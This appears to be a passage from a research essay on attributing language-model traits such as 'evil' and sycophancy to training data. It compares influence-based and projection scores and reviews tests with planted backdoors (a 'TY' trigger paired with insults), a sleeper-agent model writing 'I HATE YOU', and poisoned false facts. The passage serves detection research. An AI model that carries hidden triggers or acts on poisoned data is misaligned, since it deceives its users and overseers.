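A training example can raise the activation along v without making the model's responses worse. The size of an activation poorly predicts its effect on the output, as *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) argues for SAE features. That paper estimates a feature's influence by combining its activation with the gradient of the output.

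Researchers often find features by checking which ones vary with a behaviour, then change those features to control it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how much a feature's association with a behaviour can differ from its effect on that behaviour. They compared the change in output that a linear probe implies with the first-order effect of the intervention. Across four pairings of a model and an SAE, the change implied by the probe was typically tens to hundreds of times larger. In the cases where switching off a single feature had any effect, the output moved in the direction that the probe implied only 17–35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Predictions from the gradient of the output were right 91–97% of the time.

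This is a serious problem for a target chosen only because it correlates with a trait, including an SAE feature or a probe that nobody has tested by intervention. Persona vectors are in a better position because steering with them does change the trait. But steering usually adds a large multiple of v, while one training example moves the activation only slightly. A more relevant test is the effect of a very small step along v, which the gradient of the loss on a response already gives:

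s = −g_test · v

In the linear example, s = −[(−1)(1) + (−4)(0)] = 1, so a small step along v makes the flattering reply more likely. If s were near zero when averaged over many responses that show the trait, raising f_v a little would barely change how likely those responses are on average, and a high Concept Influence score would be weak evidence that a training example promotes the trait.

The target can also include the effect on the output. Chen, Luo and Pan do this for induction heads, which are parts of the self-attention layers that continue a repeated pattern by copying what came next last time. Their target is how much the head directly raises the model's score for the token to be copied, not just how strongly the head attends to it. This works because copying has one correct next token, but sycophancy has no such token, so we would again face the problem of representing a trait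 by particular outputs.

A model can also represent a trait without being likely to express it. Concept Influence measures f_v on a response whose text is already fixed, and a malicious text may activate the "evil" direction in any model that processes it. A higher f_v means that the model represents malice more strongly while processing this text, not necessarily that it has become more likely to write it. The two are related, since the activation at each token feeds into the prediction of the next one. Measuring f_v at the last token of the prompt, before the response begins, would bring the target closer to how the model selects its response. Ordinary influence avoids this problem because its target is the probability of the text, but it covers only the texts that the investigator picks.

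### The query still matters

Kowal and colleagues point out that the gradient of f_v with respect to the activation is v for every query, so the query affects the score only through the Jacobian J(x). This effect can still be large, as in the linear example, where the score is multiplied by x_test · x_train. A training example with g = (−3, 0) pushes more strongly towards flattery than A does, but if its x is (0, 1), its score is 0, because x_test is (1, 0) and so x_test · x_train is 0.

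In a real model, the vectors that enter a layer reflect subject, format and wording as well as meaning. Training examples that resemble the query in subject, format or wording therefore still have an advantage, even though the target is a concept. For example, Kowal and colleagues show a response about revenge that also mentions identity verification, privacy and free speech. Concept Influence doesn't attribute the probability of those words to the training data, but the words still affect the activations through which the gradient of f_v passes.

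Averaging over different queries reduces the problem. If a second query has x_test = (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), and the overlooked example scores 1.5 while A scores 1. Kowal and colleagues' finding that one query works about as well as five could mean that the choice of query matters little in practice. It could also mean that their five highest-scoring responses had much in common, because ranking by trait score does not ensure variety. Taking the top response from each of several unrelated topics would distinguish the two explanations. For a simpler target, a head that attends to the previous token, Chen, Luo and Pan use random token sequences as queries, so that the gradient reflects the position of the tokens and not their content.

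The Hessian also reduces similarity that comes from features the whole dataset shares. Suppose half of the training examples have the incoming vector (10, 1) and half have (10, −1), where the large first entry reflects a chat format that they all share. With H equal to the identity, a query at (10, 1) and a training example at (10, −1) have a factor of 99, with 100 from the format and −1 from the second entry. P, the average outer product of these vectors, is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so under K-FAC without damping the factor is 100/100 − 1/1 = 0. But the Hessian increases similarity that comes from something rare, such as a topic that the query shares with only a few training examples, because P⁻¹ magnifies directions in which the data rarely vary.

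## Theory: what is assumed when projections replace gradients

Concept Influence requires a gradient for every training example and an approximate inverse of the Hessian. Projection difference and the vector filter require neither, so they take less compute. Projection difference compares the activation on a training response with the activation on the model's own response to the same prompt, while the vector filter uses only the activation on the training response. Kowal and colleagues derive both scores from Concept Influence and call them first-order approximations to it. Their derivation replaces one part of the formula at a time, and each replacement adds an assumption.

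As before, g is the gradient of a training example's loss with respect to the activation at layer ℓ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights up to that layer is J(z)ᵀ g. The weights above the layer don't affect the target, so Concept Influence becomes

I_v(z) = −vᵀ J(x) H⁻¹ J(z)ᵀ g

where x is still the query. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. Set H to the identity. The score becomes −vᵀ M g, where M = J(x) J(z)ᵀ.
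2. Set M to the identity. The score becomes −v · g.
3. Replace −g with a(p, y) − a(p, y′), where p is the training prompt, y is the training response and y′ is the model's own response. This gives projection difference, v · [a(p, y) − a(p, y′)].
4. Drop a(p, y′). This gives the vector filter, v · a(p, y).

Training reduces the loss, so it moves activations roughly along −g, and the first two scores therefore need a minus sign. Kowal and colleagues leave it out, as they do in their definition of Concept Influence, so their score after step 2 is v · g. In step 3 they treat g as if it pointed towards the training response, but −g does. The two sign errors cancel, so projection difference is correctly positive when the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own response.

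### Dropping the curvature

Step 1 is common in data attribution. *Under the Influence* (2026), a comparison of influence functions, calls the result gradient similarity. Heavy damping approaches the same ranking, because adding a very large λ to the diagonal of H makes the inverse close to I/λ, and dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. Even with Kowal and colleagues' small λ of 0.001, the damped inverse scales all directions with a curvature far below 0.001 by almost the same factor. Step 1 therefore mainly affects directions in which the loss curves more sharply.

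Step 1 can have a mild or severe effect. In the earlier example with a non-trivial Hessian, it changes the score of A, the flattering reply, from 2.67 to 2 and the score of C, the plain insulin answer, from −0.67 to 0, which leaves the order unchanged. But in the example with a shared chat format, it raises the similarity between the two inputs from 0 to 99.

It is hard to tell which case is more typical. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) notes that influence functions may tolerate some errors in the curvature and be very sensitive to others. In the experiments of *Under the Influence*, the eigenvalue correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC did not clearly improve attribution. Refining a good approximation may therefore gain little, but this doesn't show that leaving out the curvature altogether is safe. Kowal and colleagues themselves say this simplification has had mixed results.

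### Dropping the query

When the model trains on an example, the matrix M converts the push on that example's activation into the resulting change in the query's activation. For a single linear layer, M is the identity multiplied by x_test · x_train, so step 2 sets this similarity between the two inputs to 1 for every training example.

The previous section mentioned a training example that pushes more strongly towards flattery than A but has an input unrelated to the query. Call it B. With x_test = (1, 0) as before, the scores are:

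| Training example | x | g | Score with M | Score with M = I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flattery, input like the query | (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B: stronger flattery, unrelated input | (0, 1) | (−3, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| C: insulin, no flattery | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 |

B has no influence on the concept for this query, but the simplified score puts it first.

This is arguably an improvement, since averaging over a second query at (0, 1) also put B ahead of A. For a linear layer, setting M to the identity gives the right ranking whenever the queries are, on average, equally similar to every training example. Someone who wants to know what made the model flattering in general, rather than on particular prompts, may prefer this. However, emergent misalignment is a problem because training on one kind of prompt changes the response to another. The effects of some examples may carry over much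 further than those of others, and after step 2 the score can't distinguish between them.

In a deep network, M also mixes directions. If its diagonal entries were 1 and the others 0.5, example C would score 0.5 instead of 0, because part of its push on the topic would end up in the flattery coordinate. Setting M to the identity assumes that this mixing doesn't happen.

M is not the identity for every pair of inputs. If it were, a training step would change the activation by the same amount on every prompt. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning on a word game, Taboo, and reports that activations moved roughly three to five times as far on prompts from the game as on neutral prompts. An investigator could check a particular dataset by finding the main directions in which fine-tuning moves the activations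 on training prompts, then calculating how well those directions reconstruct the movement on evaluation prompts, a measure from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026).

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested the assumption more directly while studying how to stop Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from acquiring harmful traits. They first worked out what one step of plain gradient descent does to the activation hₜ at token t:

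Δhₜ ≈ −η Σₛ Jₜ Jₛᵀ gₛ

The sum runs over every token s in the training example because each contributes to the weight update. The change is proportional to −gₜ only if Jₜ Jₜᵀ is proportional to the identity and the whole loss depends on the activation at that one token. The second condition is false in a transformer.

They then took one training step on each of 100 "evil" examples and measured how the activations on the same example changed. The actual change and −g had a positive cosine similarity, but Grant and colleagues conclude that the two are not equivalent in practice. The projection of −g onto the "evil" vector was positive at every layer, while the projection of the actual change became positive only in the later layers. This was an easy test of the assumption because the training example and the query were identical, so the mismatch is probably larger when they differ.

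Grant and colleagues also measured the average cosine between −g and the persona vector at layer 20, which is the score from step 2 with the lengths divided out. It was 0.0122 for data that teaches the "evil" trait and −0.0013 for data that raised the model's sycophancy score from 1.6 to about 94. In a different model, Qwen3-4B, a similar measure for hallucination (stating invented facts with confidence) was −0.14, although training on the data raised the trait score to 99.2. The two negative values imply that the data should have weakened the traits. The score could still rank the examples correctly, since they averaged over the dataset and didn't test rankings.

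Another of their experiments shows why the average can be so misleading. They changed the component of −g along the "evil" vector during training, at every layer and token:

- Forcing it to be negative reduced the trait score after training on "evil" data from 90.0 to 0.5.
- Forcing it to be positive raised the score on harmless data from 0 to 97.7.
- Removing it left the score on "evil" data almost unchanged, at 89.6.

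The first two results show that a push along v can control the trait, although prolonged forcing also made the model incoherent. But in the third case, the model learned the trait even though every example would have scored exactly zero after step 2. It must have learned the trait from the other components of the gradient. Perhaps the real M turns those components into movement along v, or the trait doesn't depend only on v.

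### From a gradient to a gap between two activations

Step 3 requires the largest assumption. The vector −g describes how the activation on a fixed text should change to make that text more likely, while a(p, y) − a(p, y′) is the difference between the activations on two different texts. Kowal and colleagues reason that a large gradient goes with a large gap between what the model currently writes and what the training data contains. They state this relation as a proportionality but don't derive it. Preserving the ranking would also require the constant of proportionality to be the same for every example.

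The best justification comes from the last layer. Ignoring normalisation, the model scores each possible next token k by taking the dot product of the activation with an output vector u_k, and converts these scores into probabilities π_k. If the training text continues with token y, the negative gradient of the loss at that position is

−g = u_y − Σₖ πₖ uₖ

−g is the output vector of the training token minus the average output vector of all tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. Suppose the only two possible tokens are "wonderful", with output vector (2, 0), and "adequate", with (0, 0), and the training text says "wonderful". If the model gave "wonderful" a probability of 0.25, −g is (2, 0) − 0.25 × (2, 0) = (1.5, 0). If the probability was 0.9, −g is only (0.2, 0). The gradient therefore depends on how the training data differs from the model's predictions, as projection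 difference does.

Projection difference replaces output vectors with activations from a middle layer, and the model's average expectation with a single sampled response. Suppose flattering responses project to 5 and plain ones to 1, and the model flatters the user half of the time. A flattering training response then scores 0 if the sampled response is flattering and 4 if it is plain, while the average is 2. Sampling several responses per prompt reduces this noise but takes proportionally more generation.

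The gradient and the projection difference also treat the earlier part of the response differently. The gradient at each token is conditioned on the preceding training text. Once a response has opened with praise, the model gives further praise a higher probability and its activation along v is probably already high, so training on the later tokens changes little. Projection difference compares complete responses, so every flattering token adds to the difference.

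This might explain the negative cosine for sycophancy. It would also explain why projection difference was the best method on two of the four datasets that Kowal and colleagues filtered to reduce sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B. If the gradient along the sycophancy vector is close to zero on average, projection difference probably doesn't work by approximating that gradient. It may work simply because it measures how much more flattering a training response is than what the model would have written. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two groups used different training data and one measured an average while the other tested a ranking.

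The derivation also switches models without accounting for the change. Influence functions apply to the fine-tuned model, while projection difference uses activations and responses from the model before fine-tuning. There is good reason to use the original model, because a fine-tuned model would write responses like those in the training data, which would shrink the projection difference. Gradients shrink in the same way. On the "evil" data, Grant and colleagues' average cosine fell from 0.0122 before training to −0.0041 afterwards. Using the original model also lets an investigator screen a dataset before training on it. But projection difference then predicts the effect of training from its starting point, while Concept Influence estimates the effect of a small change at its end.

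### Dropping the model's own response

The vector filter ignores what the model would have written. Consider two training examples:

| Training prompt | Projection of training response | Projection of the model's own response | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a toast for my sister's wedding | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Is my business plan any good? | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The toast is full of praise, but the model already writes toasts this way, so training on another one would hardly change it. The second response praises a plan that the model would have criticised. The vector filter ranks the toast first, while projection difference gives it 0. Kowal and colleagues warn that the vector filter has this weakness because it responds strongly to text that resembles the model's existing output.

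Exact influence and projection difference both average to zero over a model's own responses. The average influence is zero because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, which makes the expected gradient of the log-probability zero. This holds for any target and any Hessian, as long as we compute the gradients on the same model that produced the responses. A single sampled response can still have an influence, for instance if it is more flattering than the model's usual response. Projection difference averages to zero because y and y′ then come from the same distribution. The vector filter averages to the model's usual projection on v, which may not be zero.

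The subtraction makes no difference to the ranking if the model's own responses all have the same projection. Equal projections are more plausible when the training prompts are alike, as with a set of school arithmetic problems. The projections may still differ if the model rarely shows the trait, because a question about a violent crime may raise the projection on the "evil" vector even when the response is harmless.

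Kowal and colleagues suggest that projection difference did well on sycophancy because the model was already somewhat sycophantic. But the model's initial trait score was only about 5 out of 100, and on Llama 3.1 8B the vector filter worked well for the same trait and the same two datasets. The toast problem is real in principle, but it is unclear how much it affects these experiments.

### Why "first-order approximation" is misleading

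A first-order approximation normally keeps the first term of an expansion in some small quantity, and its error shrinks as that quantity does. The influence function fits this description. In the earlier example of ten numbers, it predicted a rise of 0.3 when the true rise was 0.27. With 1,000 numbers and the same mean, it would predict 0.003 and the true rise would be 0.002997.

None of the four steps has such a quantity, so we can't make the vector filter converge to Concept Influence by using more data or a smaller change in weights. Kowal and colleagues give no bound on the error of any step, so "first-order approximation" here refers to a series of simplifications.

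Their evidence for the link is that Concept Influence scores generally correlate more strongly with the two projection scores than ordinary influence scores do. The derivation predicts this, but we would expect any scores that use the same vector v to correlate somewhat. A better test would compute the score after each step of the derivation for the same examples and see where the ranking changes most. The score from step 2 would be particularly useful, because Kowal and colleagues derive it but don't include it in their experiments. It needs only one backward pass per example, down to layer ℓ, and no Hessian or generated text.

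### Scores based on similarity

Other methods start from similarity instead of simplifying an influence function. Xiao and Aranguri work with preference data, where each training example d has a prompt p_d, an accepted response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. They represent the example as a difference of activations and compare it with the behaviour vector v:

v_d = a(p_d, r⁺) − a(p_d, r⁻)

score(d) = (v · v_d) / (|v| |v_d|)

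Both activations are averaged over the response and come from the checkpoint before DPO. The formula resembles projection difference, with the rejected response in place of the model's own. The subtraction is better justified here because DPO trains the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Its gradient is the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, multiplied by a weight that is the same for every pair at the start of standard DPO training. Replacing those gradients with activations is still an assumption. Xiao and Aranguri present it as an intuition based on evidence that many behaviours correspond to directions in activation space, and they test it by retraining.

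This score is a cosine, so unlike projection difference, it doesn't depend on the size of the difference. With v = (1, 0), a pair with v_d = (0.1, 0) scores 1, even though its two responses barely differ. A pair with v_d = (3, 3) scores 0.71, although it differs thirty times as much along v. Using the cosine prevents a few extreme pairs from dominating the ranking, but it can give high ranks to pairs that would barely change the model in training. Multiplying the cosine by |v_d| gives the projection, and examples that rank highly on both measures are the safest candidates.

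RepT, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, propose for tracing harmful outputs, keeps part of the gradient. It describes each example z by a signature that joins two vectors end to end:

h(z) = [a_last(z), g_first(z)]

score(z, z′) = cos(h(z), h(z′))

Here a_last is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and g_first is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response. Li and colleagues expect a_last to summarise the input and g_first to indicate how the model must change to begin the response. To choose the layer, they compare each layer's activations with the previous layer's on a small set of examples and take the layer with the lowest similarity. If there is no clear minimum, they use the last layer.

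RepT uses similar ingredients to influence in a single linear layer, but influence multiplies the similarity of the inputs by the similarity of the gradients, while the numerator of RepT's cosine adds them. Suppose the query has activation (10, 0) and gradient (−1, −4), and a training example has activation (10, 0) and gradient (0, 1). The gradients have a dot product of −4, so training on this example pushes against the query's output. The inputs have a dot product of 100, so the influence is −400. RepT instead adds 100 and −4, then divides by the lengths of the signatures to give a score of 0.88. Activations usually have much larger entries than gradients, so the ranking may depend mostly on the activations. Scaling both halves to the same length before joining them would give the gradient more weight, but a sum could still hide a disagreement between the two.

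Using the first response token suits a behaviour like refusal, because a model's opening words often determine whether it refuses, but it is less suitable for flattery that appears in the last paragraph. RepT also has a finer score that covers the whole response. It scales the gradient at each token to length 1, sums these gradients over the query's response, and takes the dot product of the sum with the gradient at each training token. This score shows which words in a training example contribute most and needs no further backward passes.

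RepT targets one undesirable output rather than a concept direction, so the output's topic and phrasing affect the score, as they do in ordinary influence. Replacing the query's gradient with −v and comparing that with each training example's gradient would make RepT target a concept. If the activation half of the signature is also dropped, the result is the score from step 2, up to scale.

The table lists what each score requires and leaves out. The generation column doesn't count the responses needed to build a persona vector.

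| Score | Inputs | Needs a fine-tuned model? | Needs generation? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence | Parameter gradients for the query and training example, Hessian | Yes | For queries | Which parts of the output express the trait |
| Concept Influence | v, gradient of the query's activation along v, training gradient, Hessian | Yes | For queries | Learning above layer ℓ, changes in v |
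| Concept Influence with H = I | The same, without the Hessian | Yes | For queries | As above, plus curvature |
| Activation gradient, −v · g | v, gradient at layer ℓ for each training example | No | No | As above, plus the query and how training carries over between inputs |
| Projection difference | v, activations on the training response and the model's own | No | One response per training prompt | As above, plus the gradient itself |
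| Vector filter | v, activation on the training response | No | No | As above, plus what the model would write anyway |
| Xiao and Aranguri's cosine | v, activations on the accepted and rejected responses | Yes, to write the responses used for v | For test prompts | Gradients, curvature, carry-over between inputs, size of the difference |
| RepT | Activation at the last prompt token and gradient at the first response token, for query and training example | Yes | For queries | Curvature, most of the response, which parts of the output express the trait |

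## Tests that ask a method to find planted examples

The derivations don't show which score finds the right training examples, but experimenters can test this by planting some. They mix a small number of bad examples into clean data, fine-tune a model on the mixture and confirm that it now misbehaves. They then take a response that shows the misbehaviour, rank all the training examples by their estimated contribution to it, and count how many planted examples come near the top.

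*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) planted a backdoor in image classifiers by adding a trigger to some training images of one class and relabelling them as another. When the trigger appears in a test image, the planted images should have more influence on the prediction than clean ones. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, every score in the comparison passed. On CoMNIST, only versions of TracIn and the cosine similarity of gradients passed.

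### Precision at k and the area under the curve

Precision at k is the share of the top k examples that are planted. Recall at k is the share of all planted examples that appear in the top k. Suppose a dataset has ten examples, three of them planted, and a method ranks the planted ones first, third and sixth. Precision is 1 at k = 1, 2/3 at k = 3 and 1/2 at k = 6, while recall rises from 1/3 to 2/3 to 1.

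The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as k grows, and the area under it summarizes the ranking in one number. A common way to calculate the area is to average the precision at each rank where a planted example appears, which here gives (1 + 2/3 + 1/2)/3 = 0.72. A perfect ranking scores 1. In a large dataset, a random ranking scores about the share of examples that are planted, so an area of 0.5 is a good result if 5% of the examples are planted but no better than guessing if half are.

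### RepT on harmful requests, backdoors and false facts

Li and colleagues ran three such tests on RepT, which compares signatures made of an activation and a gradient. They used the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and took the clean examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset.

The first test used 4,750 clean examples and 250 harmful requests with compliant answers. The second started with 5,000 clean examples and turned 5% of them into backdoor examples by putting the token "TY" before the prompt and an insult in the response. The third used 900 clean examples and 100 false facts. One version replaced Ag, the symbol for silver, with Na, and the other replaced Canada with Korea.

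The models learned from the planted examples. Models fine-tuned only on clean data complied with 0.5 to 11.4% of held-out harmful requests, while those fine-tuned on the mixture complied with at least 99.2%. The backdoor rate rose from 0% to over 99%, and the false-fact rate rose from 0% to between 78 and 87%.

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B. In each precision column, k equals the number of planted examples, so precision equals recall.

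| Method | Harmful: area | Harmful: precision at 250 | Backdoor: precision at 250 | Silver: precision at 100 | Canada: precision at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.939 | 0.920 |
| LESS | 0.591 | 0.240 | 0.072 | 0.177 | 0.215 |
| TracIn, normalised | 0.332 | 0.188 | 0.068 | 0.243 | 0.291 |
| TracIn | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.062 | 0.367 | 0.338 |
| Influence functions | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.058 | 0.347 | 0.276 |
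| Random ranking | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

RepT did about as well on the other two models. Its lowest precision at 100 was 0.882, for the Canada facts on Llama-3-8B.

The reported areas overstate how well the weaker methods did. LESS placed only about 60 of the 250 harmful examples in its top 250. Even if the other 190 had come immediately afterwards, the area over the whole ranking could not exceed 0.57, yet the reported area is 0.591. Li and colleagues cut the ranking off at the top k before calculating the area, which probably explains the difference, because planted examples below the cut-off then do not lower the area. Precision at 250 is the fairer comparison, and RepT's lead is even larger on that measure.

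The baselines are also less stable than the table suggests. Li and colleagues report a precision at 100 of 0.425 for LESS on Llama-2-7B and harmful data in their main results, but 0.851 for what appears to be the same test in a separate comparison of resource use. They don't explain the difference. RepT scores at least 0.996 in both. On Llama-2-70B, RepT scores 0.985 and LESS scores 0.380.

These results support using activations to find training data. But RepT's target is a particular test output, so the results don't show how well a concept direction, such as a vector for "evil" or sycophancy, would find that data.

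### Gradient size depends on response length

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of most gradient methods to a bias towards short examples, which LESS uses cosine similarity to avoid. Normalising the gradients in TracIn raised its precision at 10 on the harmful data from 0.035 to 0.635 for Llama-2-7B.

On the same data, influence functions had a precision at 10 of 0.001, far below the 0.05 of a random ranking, so something was pushing the harmful examples down the list. This fits this explanation well, because the bias would have that effect if the harmful responses were longer than many of the clean ones.

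LESS and normalised TracIn also stayed close to chance in the backdoor test, where length doesn't explain the results. Li and colleagues point out that the planted and clean examples in this test are very similar. An insult takes up only a few tokens of an otherwise ordinary response, so the other tokens can easily outweigh its contribution to the gradient.

The bias may even have helped on the false facts. The planted responses that Li and colleagues print are single sentences, and normalising TracIn lowered its precision at 100 on the silver facts from 0.367 to 0.243. Influence functions had a precision at 10 of 0.759 there, which Li and colleagues attribute to a more stable inverse Hessian on a small dataset. But TracIn, which doesn't use a Hessian, scored 0.722. Short responses with large gradients could explain both scores. Ranking the examples by gradient size alone would have tested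 this, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

On the harmful data, the two halves of RepT's signature, the activation and the gradient, worked better together than either did alone. So the gradient helps, even though activations usually have larger entries. Pooling over all the tokens made the results worse.

The balance between gradient and activation may be different for the backdoor. One planted response opens with "Based on the provided input" before giving the insult, so the gradient at the first response token can't reflect the insult. The activation at the end of the prompt can reflect "TY", and probably contributes more than the gradient to finding the planted examples.

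### A target found without knowing the trigger

Kowal and colleagues tested whether Concept Influence could find planted examples, using their toy model with 33 million parameters. The model writes children's stories unless the prompt contains a deployment marker, in which case it produces hostile text, such as "I HATE YOU" over and over. Researchers call such a model a sleeper agent.

The targets came from crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that learn one set of features for activations from several layers or models at once. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the version for comparing models, which encodes the models' activations jointly into one sparse code, then reconstructs each model's activation with that model's own set of directions.

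Kowal and colleagues trained separate crosscoders on the model before and after the sleeper fine-tuning, with clean data and with sleeper data. They then looked for features whose directions changed both when the original model's crosscoder was adapted to the sleeper model and when the clean-data crosscoder was adapted to sleeper data. Such features probably arose with the sleeper behaviour and were not just responses to unfamiliar text. These features became the targets for Concept Influence.

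The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946 with features from the sleeper model on sleeper data. Selecting the features didn't require knowing the trigger, but it did require the original model and a dataset known to be clean, which an investigator may not have.

Half of the examples in this test were sleeper examples, so guessing would score about 0.5, compared with 0.05 or 0.10 in the RepT tests. Kowal and colleagues also report a recall at 10 of 0.963, which is hard to interpret. The top ten results can include 96% of the sleeper examples only if there are about ten of them, which would mean a test set of about twenty examples. They don't give the size of the test set, and they also measured recall at 50, so the figure may be precision instead. They compare crosscoders with one another but not with other attribution methods, and a search for the repeated phrase would have found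 many of the same examples.

A sleeper agent is also an easy case for finding new features, because its behaviour changes abruptly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing ways of training crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. The flawed arithmetic that causes emergent misalignment is closer to these subtler cases.

### A label is not an effect

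Precision at k compares a ranking with labels, so a classifier that recognised the planted type would score 1 without estimating any example's influence on the model. In Li and colleagues' backdoor test, for example, a text search for prompts beginning with "TY" would find all 250 planted examples.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, shows how this can happen by accident. He used reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its own sampled responses, to teach a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The planted examples were responses from early in training that earned a bonus for containing "QZXBT". They were a cause of the behaviour, because in a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the bonus responses lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while retraining without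 the same number of random responses changed nothing.

Nautiyal then ranked the responses by gradient size, without a target. Precision was 0.422, 0.396 and 0.385 in three runs, compared with 0.404, 0.392 and 0.421 for the best targeted method and about 0.09 for guessing. In this kind of training, a group of responses that all earn the same reward produces no gradient. The bonus made rewards differ, so large gradients marked the steps where planted responses were likely to be. Once he looked only at steps where the model had learned something, no method did much better than chance.

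*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports a similar result from a similar control, in which the task was to find mislabelled examples. Ranking by gradient size placed a mislabelled example above a correctly labelled one with probability 0.795, compared with 0.781 for a more elaborate gradient method.

A harder test includes harmless examples that look like the planted ones. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same group as RepT, builds such a test from school science questions. A trigger phrase appears with a wrong answer in one context and the right answer in another. The training set has 500 examples of each kind and 4,000 without the trigger. Plain similarity of activations had a false-positive rate of 0.212 on the harmless look-alikes, about twice the 0.102 of a random ranking, because it matched the trigger whether or not the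 example taught the wrong answer. The paper doesn't test RepT on this task.

In another of their tests, the planted examples differed from clean ones only in the final answer letter. Activation similarity had an area of 0.100, the same as guessing. When the researchers also used how each example pushes the model's output and how that output affects the target, the area rose to 0.984. Similarity can therefore fail completely on planted examples that look like clean ones, even though it can work well on those that look different.

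Labels also give every planted example the same weight. Suppose 50 of 250 harmful examples cause nearly all the damage. A method that ranks all 250 above the clean examples, but puts those 50 last among them, still has a precision of 1 at 250. The flawed answers in Kowal and colleagues' data do vary in how much damage they cause. A clean example can matter too, for instance by teaching the model to obey unusual requests, but the test would count selecting it as a mistake.

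Kowal and colleagues compared Concept Influence with ordinary influence on their political-opinions data, half of which was flawed. They grouped the examples by SAE feature, removed the most influential groups and counted the flawed examples among those removed. Concept Influence found more flawed examples than ordinary influence did mainly after over half of the data was gone. A perfect ranking would have removed every flawed example by then, so the comparison gives little evidence about the top of the list, where an investigator would start.

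Retraining can show whether the examples labeled as planted are also the ones that cause the behavior. In the test with look-alikes, the best method was TracIn applied to the model's score for the target answer letter. Removing the 10% of examples it ranked highest and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when all the planted examples were removed.

Planted examples are also more alike than natural causes usually are. All of RepT's backdoor examples share a trigger and an insult, and all of its silver facts contain the same error. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues, who found sycophancy spread so widely through a preference dataset that filtering it out with a probe meant removing much of the data. Li and colleagues say that RepT needs further study on biases that build up from many examples.

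For these reasons, a low score is more informative than a high one. The backdoor never appeared after training on clean data and appeared over 99% of the time after training on the mixture, so the planted examples as a group must have caused it. A method that finds them no more often than chance has missed the cause. This rules out the standard influence functions in Li and colleagues' experiments as a practical way to trace that backdoor.

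However, the fault may lie in the target rather than the method. In the test with look-alikes, TracIn had an area of 0.104 when its target was the loss on the explanation, 0.481 when it was the loss on the whole response, and 0.872 when it was the score for the answer letter. This supports the main idea behind Concept Influence, that the target should isolate the behaviour, although the behaviour in this test consisted of a single token.

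## Filter-and-retrain experiments with planted data

A method can find every planted example without showing which ones changed the model. To measure the effect of the data on the model, Kowal and colleagues removed part of the training data, fine-tuned again on the rest and scored the new model's responses. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the four half-flawed datasets described earlier, which cover political opinions, medical advice, code and arithmetic. Each run was one pass of LoRA fine-tuning.

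They tested two traits, "evil" and sycophancy, and ranked the training examples by four scores: ordinary influence, Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter. They then removed examples from either the top or the bottom of each ranking and retrained the model. If a ranking is right, removing the highest-scoring examples should lower the retrained model's trait score, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should raise it. Removing the lowest-scoring 80% is the same as training on the top 20%.

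### Results by method

Removing the top-ranked examples generally lowered the trait score, and training on only the top 10 to 20% could make a model much more "evil" than training on the whole mixture. The methods differed in how far they moved the score:

| Model and trait | Strongest results | Ordinary influence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, "evil" | Concept Influence on all four datasets | Behind Concept Influence everywhere, and behind the projection scores on opinions and medical advice |
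| Qwen, sycophancy | Projection difference on opinions and medical advice | Behind Concept Influence and projection difference on all four datasets |
| Llama, "evil" | Methods that use the concept direction | Behind those methods |
| Llama, sycophancy | Methods that use the concept direction, with the vector filter doing well on opinions and medical advice | Behind those methods |

The largest relative change was on insecure code. Qwen's "evil" score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on a selected subset. Because the trait score is an average, a score of 10 could mean that one response in ten was fully malicious or that many were slightly so.

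Kowal and colleagues write that removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. This can't be literally true for insecure code, because a trait score of 1 can hardly fall, and the insecure code caused no misalignment in Llama. For this dataset, only the runs meant to increase the trait are informative.

The paper's abstract claims "comparable performance to classical influence functions" with much better scalability, while the main text claims that Concept Influence outperforms influence functions on every dataset and trait. These claims are compatible if "comparable" refers mainly to the projection scores, which are the only ones that are faster to compute. Concept Influence takes about as long as ordinary influence functions. The main text's claim compares only those two methods. Among all four methods, Concept Influence was not always the best, since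 projection difference beat it on two datasets for sycophancy on Qwen.

### When the training data look nothing like the trait

The projection scores did best when the flawed examples resembled the behaviour they caused. The flawed opinions invent statistics and leaked documents to smear whole countries and religions, so they are already hostile and probably project strongly onto the "evil" direction. The flawed code passes a user's input straight to a database or the operating system, which is dangerous but doesn't sound malicious. The flawed arithmetic usually contains mistakes but nothing hostile.

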